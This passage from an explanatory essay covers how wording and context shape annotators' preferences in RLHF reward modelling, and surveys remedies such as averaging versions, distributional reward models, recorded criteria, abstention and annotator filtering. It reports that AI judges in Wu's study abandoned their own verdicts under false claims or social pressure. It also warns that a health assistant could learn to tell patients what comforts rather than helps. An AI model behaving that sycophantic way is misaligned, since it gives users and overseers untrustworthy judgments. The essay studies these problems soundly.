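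*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar idea for differences between people. It assumes that each type of person has a fixed reward function, and its model infers a new person's function from a few of their choices. If those choices all came from the accuracy-first form, the model would treat an emphasis on accuracy as the person's own taste. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting each person's choices with several versions of the form.

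### Averaging over equivalent versions

A simpler option is to show each annotator a randomly chosen version and train the reward model as usual. If both versions are equally common, the model will learn that annotators choose A 55% of the time. Many developers already randomize which response appears on the left.

The average depends on which versions the developer includes. With three accuracy-first versions for every tone-first one, it rises to 62.5%. Two versions can also be less equivalent than they look because their wording gives annotators different information. An annotator asked "Is this response safe enough?" might reasonably suspect that someone has already raised a concern.

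Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can defensibly train on it if the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations. They don't want a model to learn the effects of surface wording or presentation order. Averaging across versions of a question can cancel those effects if they push in opposite directions, but it can't remove a bias that all the versions share.

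### When nobody recorded the context

Existing datasets rarely include everything that influenced an annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) calls these missing influences "hidden context" and shows that, on such data, ordinary reward modelling ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often it beats the others overall.

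Suppose annotators always rank three responses in the order A, B, C when they are thinking about accuracy and B, C, A when they are thinking about tone. They think about accuracy 60% of the time and tone the other 40%. The developer collects the same number of labels for each pair.

| Response | Rank when accuracy is salient | Rank when tone is salient | Comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
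| A | 1st | 3rd | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 20% | 0 |

Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, but B gets the higher score because it always beats C. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores follow the order of total wins. Without C in the data, A would get the higher score. The responses a developer happens to include can therefore determine which of the two considerations prevails.

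Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, every response has a mean and a spread:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean_A − mean_B)/√(spread_A² + spread_B²))

Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A wide spread for A would mean that its rank depends heavily on context, and a cautious developer might prefer B, which never comes last.

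They tested the approach on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels collected for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Scoring responses by the low end of the distribution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. But helpfulness and harmlessness are very different goals, so this result doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle change of wording. The spread can also be hard to separate from the score without extra labels, as the variance-aware experiments showed.

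### Asking for criteria and reasons

A developer can also ask annotators what they based their choice on. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, annotators choose between two responses. They also judge, yes or no, whether each response leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something the task needs. They then describe any leak or omission and explain their preference in their own words. Each training prompt has two to six annotators.

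*PrivacyAlign* then compares two ways of turning these annotations into a reward. In one, an AI judge reads the annotations for a prompt before scoring new responses to it. In the other, a reward model learns from annotations across the training set and scores new responses without reading any annotations. The separate judgments are useful even if the overall preference is unstable. If an annotator reverses a preference but still reports the same leak, the developer knows that the annotator still sees the leak but gives it a different weight.

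Reasons that annotators give after choosing are weaker evidence, because Wu's annotators readily justified responses they had not chosen. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test this. Stating criteria first should make choices easier to check against them, but it might also change the choices. For instance, annotators might give more weight to qualities that are easy to describe, such as accuracy, than to ones that are harder to describe, such as tact.

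Written reasons only sometimes help AI judges. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When their first answer contained only the choice, four models became significantly more likely to accept it, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Under explicit social pressure to abandon their real choice, 13 models did so at a median rate of 91.4%. These tests measured the models' later statements, so they don't show that the first verdicts were unstable, but they make AI judges an unconvincing remedy for preferences that depend on context.

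### Abstaining where versions disagree

If two versions of a question lead to opposite choices, the developer can leave the pair out. Bansal and colleagues did this when they collected choices from GPT-3.5. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders, recorded a tie if its choice flipped, and dropped ties before training.

With people, one answer per version isn't enough to identify such pairs. In the example with 70% and 40%, two annotators who see different versions will disagree 54% of the time. If both versions gave 55%, the annotators would still disagree 49.5% of the time. The developer would need about 40 labels under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single pair.

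A developer can use fewer resources by training a model that takes the version as an input and looking for pairs where its preferred response changes. However, many of those pairs will probably involve moral or political questions, which a chatbot still has to respond to. The developer might then set a rule for such cases, such as having the chatbot present both considerations or ask the user which one matters more to them.

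### Should developers drop inconsistent annotators?

Dropping everyone whose answers change, in order to keep only real preferences, removes the people who see merit in both responses and might have welcomed a compromise. Suppose 40% of annotators choose A under either version, 30% choose B under either version, and 30% follow the wording, which produces the 70% and 40% in the example. Removing the third group leaves a dataset in which everyone has a firm view and 57% prefer A, close to the original average of 55%.

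In other cases the average does change. For example, filtering the PluriHarms annotators flipped some majority verdicts on harm (18.6% by the paper's count). Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency among these annotators, so filtering would not obviously have excluded one social group, though it would still have favoured people with stricter views on harm. In the food technology survey, by contrast, inconsistency was related to cognitive capability.

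It is still unclear whether filtering improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a more selective approach. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, such as scores for a stock greeting, but for constructed preferences they recommend improving the questions and interpreting the answers cautiously. A developer who still wants to filter should train one model with the inconsistent annotators and one without, then examine the responses that the two models rank differently. Someone then has to decide whether those differences correct errors or change whose values count.

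### Are constructed judgments the right target?

One side of the dispute treats constructed judgments as usable evidence. Users also form their opinions of a reply while reading it, so an annotator's on-the-spot preference may predict theirs. This argument is strongest when annotators and users are in similar situations. It is weaker for a health assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such an assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment rather than what helps them over time.

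Others would use such judgments only after reflection, as in Gregory and colleagues' procedure. An annotator who has checked the facts and weighed the criteria can defend a judgment better than one who clicked after ten seconds. But two careful procedures might lead the same person to different conclusions, and more reflection doesn't necessarily show which is right. Gregory and colleagues concede that their method would affect people's values, as every method does. Its advantage is a record of what people considered, which others can inspect and challenge.

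A more radical view is that preferences are the wrong basis altogether. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) made a version of this argument about surveys in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*. They thought a dollar answer to a question about a public issue expresses an attitude, such as concern or outrage, better than it expresses an economic preference. An official could still learn from the answer which issues people care about, but should not read it as the price they would pay.

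Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons. They propose aligning an AI system instead with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Under such standards, an AI tutor would have to help students learn, even if annotators preferred replies that did the students' homework.

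Judging responses against standards still requires human judgment, because people have to write the standards and decide whether a response meets them. Those judgments can also depend on wording. But they may be steadier, since an annotator answering "Did the tutor explain the step?" has less to make up on the spot than one answering "Which reply do I like?"

No single approach to wording effects will suit every label, because annotators have different roles. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgments, those who provide evidence, and those who have the authority to decide. He recommends splitting annotation into dimensions so that each can follow the most suitable model. If annotators are applying a company's formatting rules, a wording effect is a mistake, and the company should clarify the rules. If they are providing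 evidence about what users find clear, developers can measure the effect and correct for it. But if they are deciding on the public's behalf how a chatbot should discuss abortion, a wording effect means that whoever wrote the question has made part of the decision for them. Correcting the score afterwards would not return that decision to the annotators, so they should also have a say in how the question is worded.
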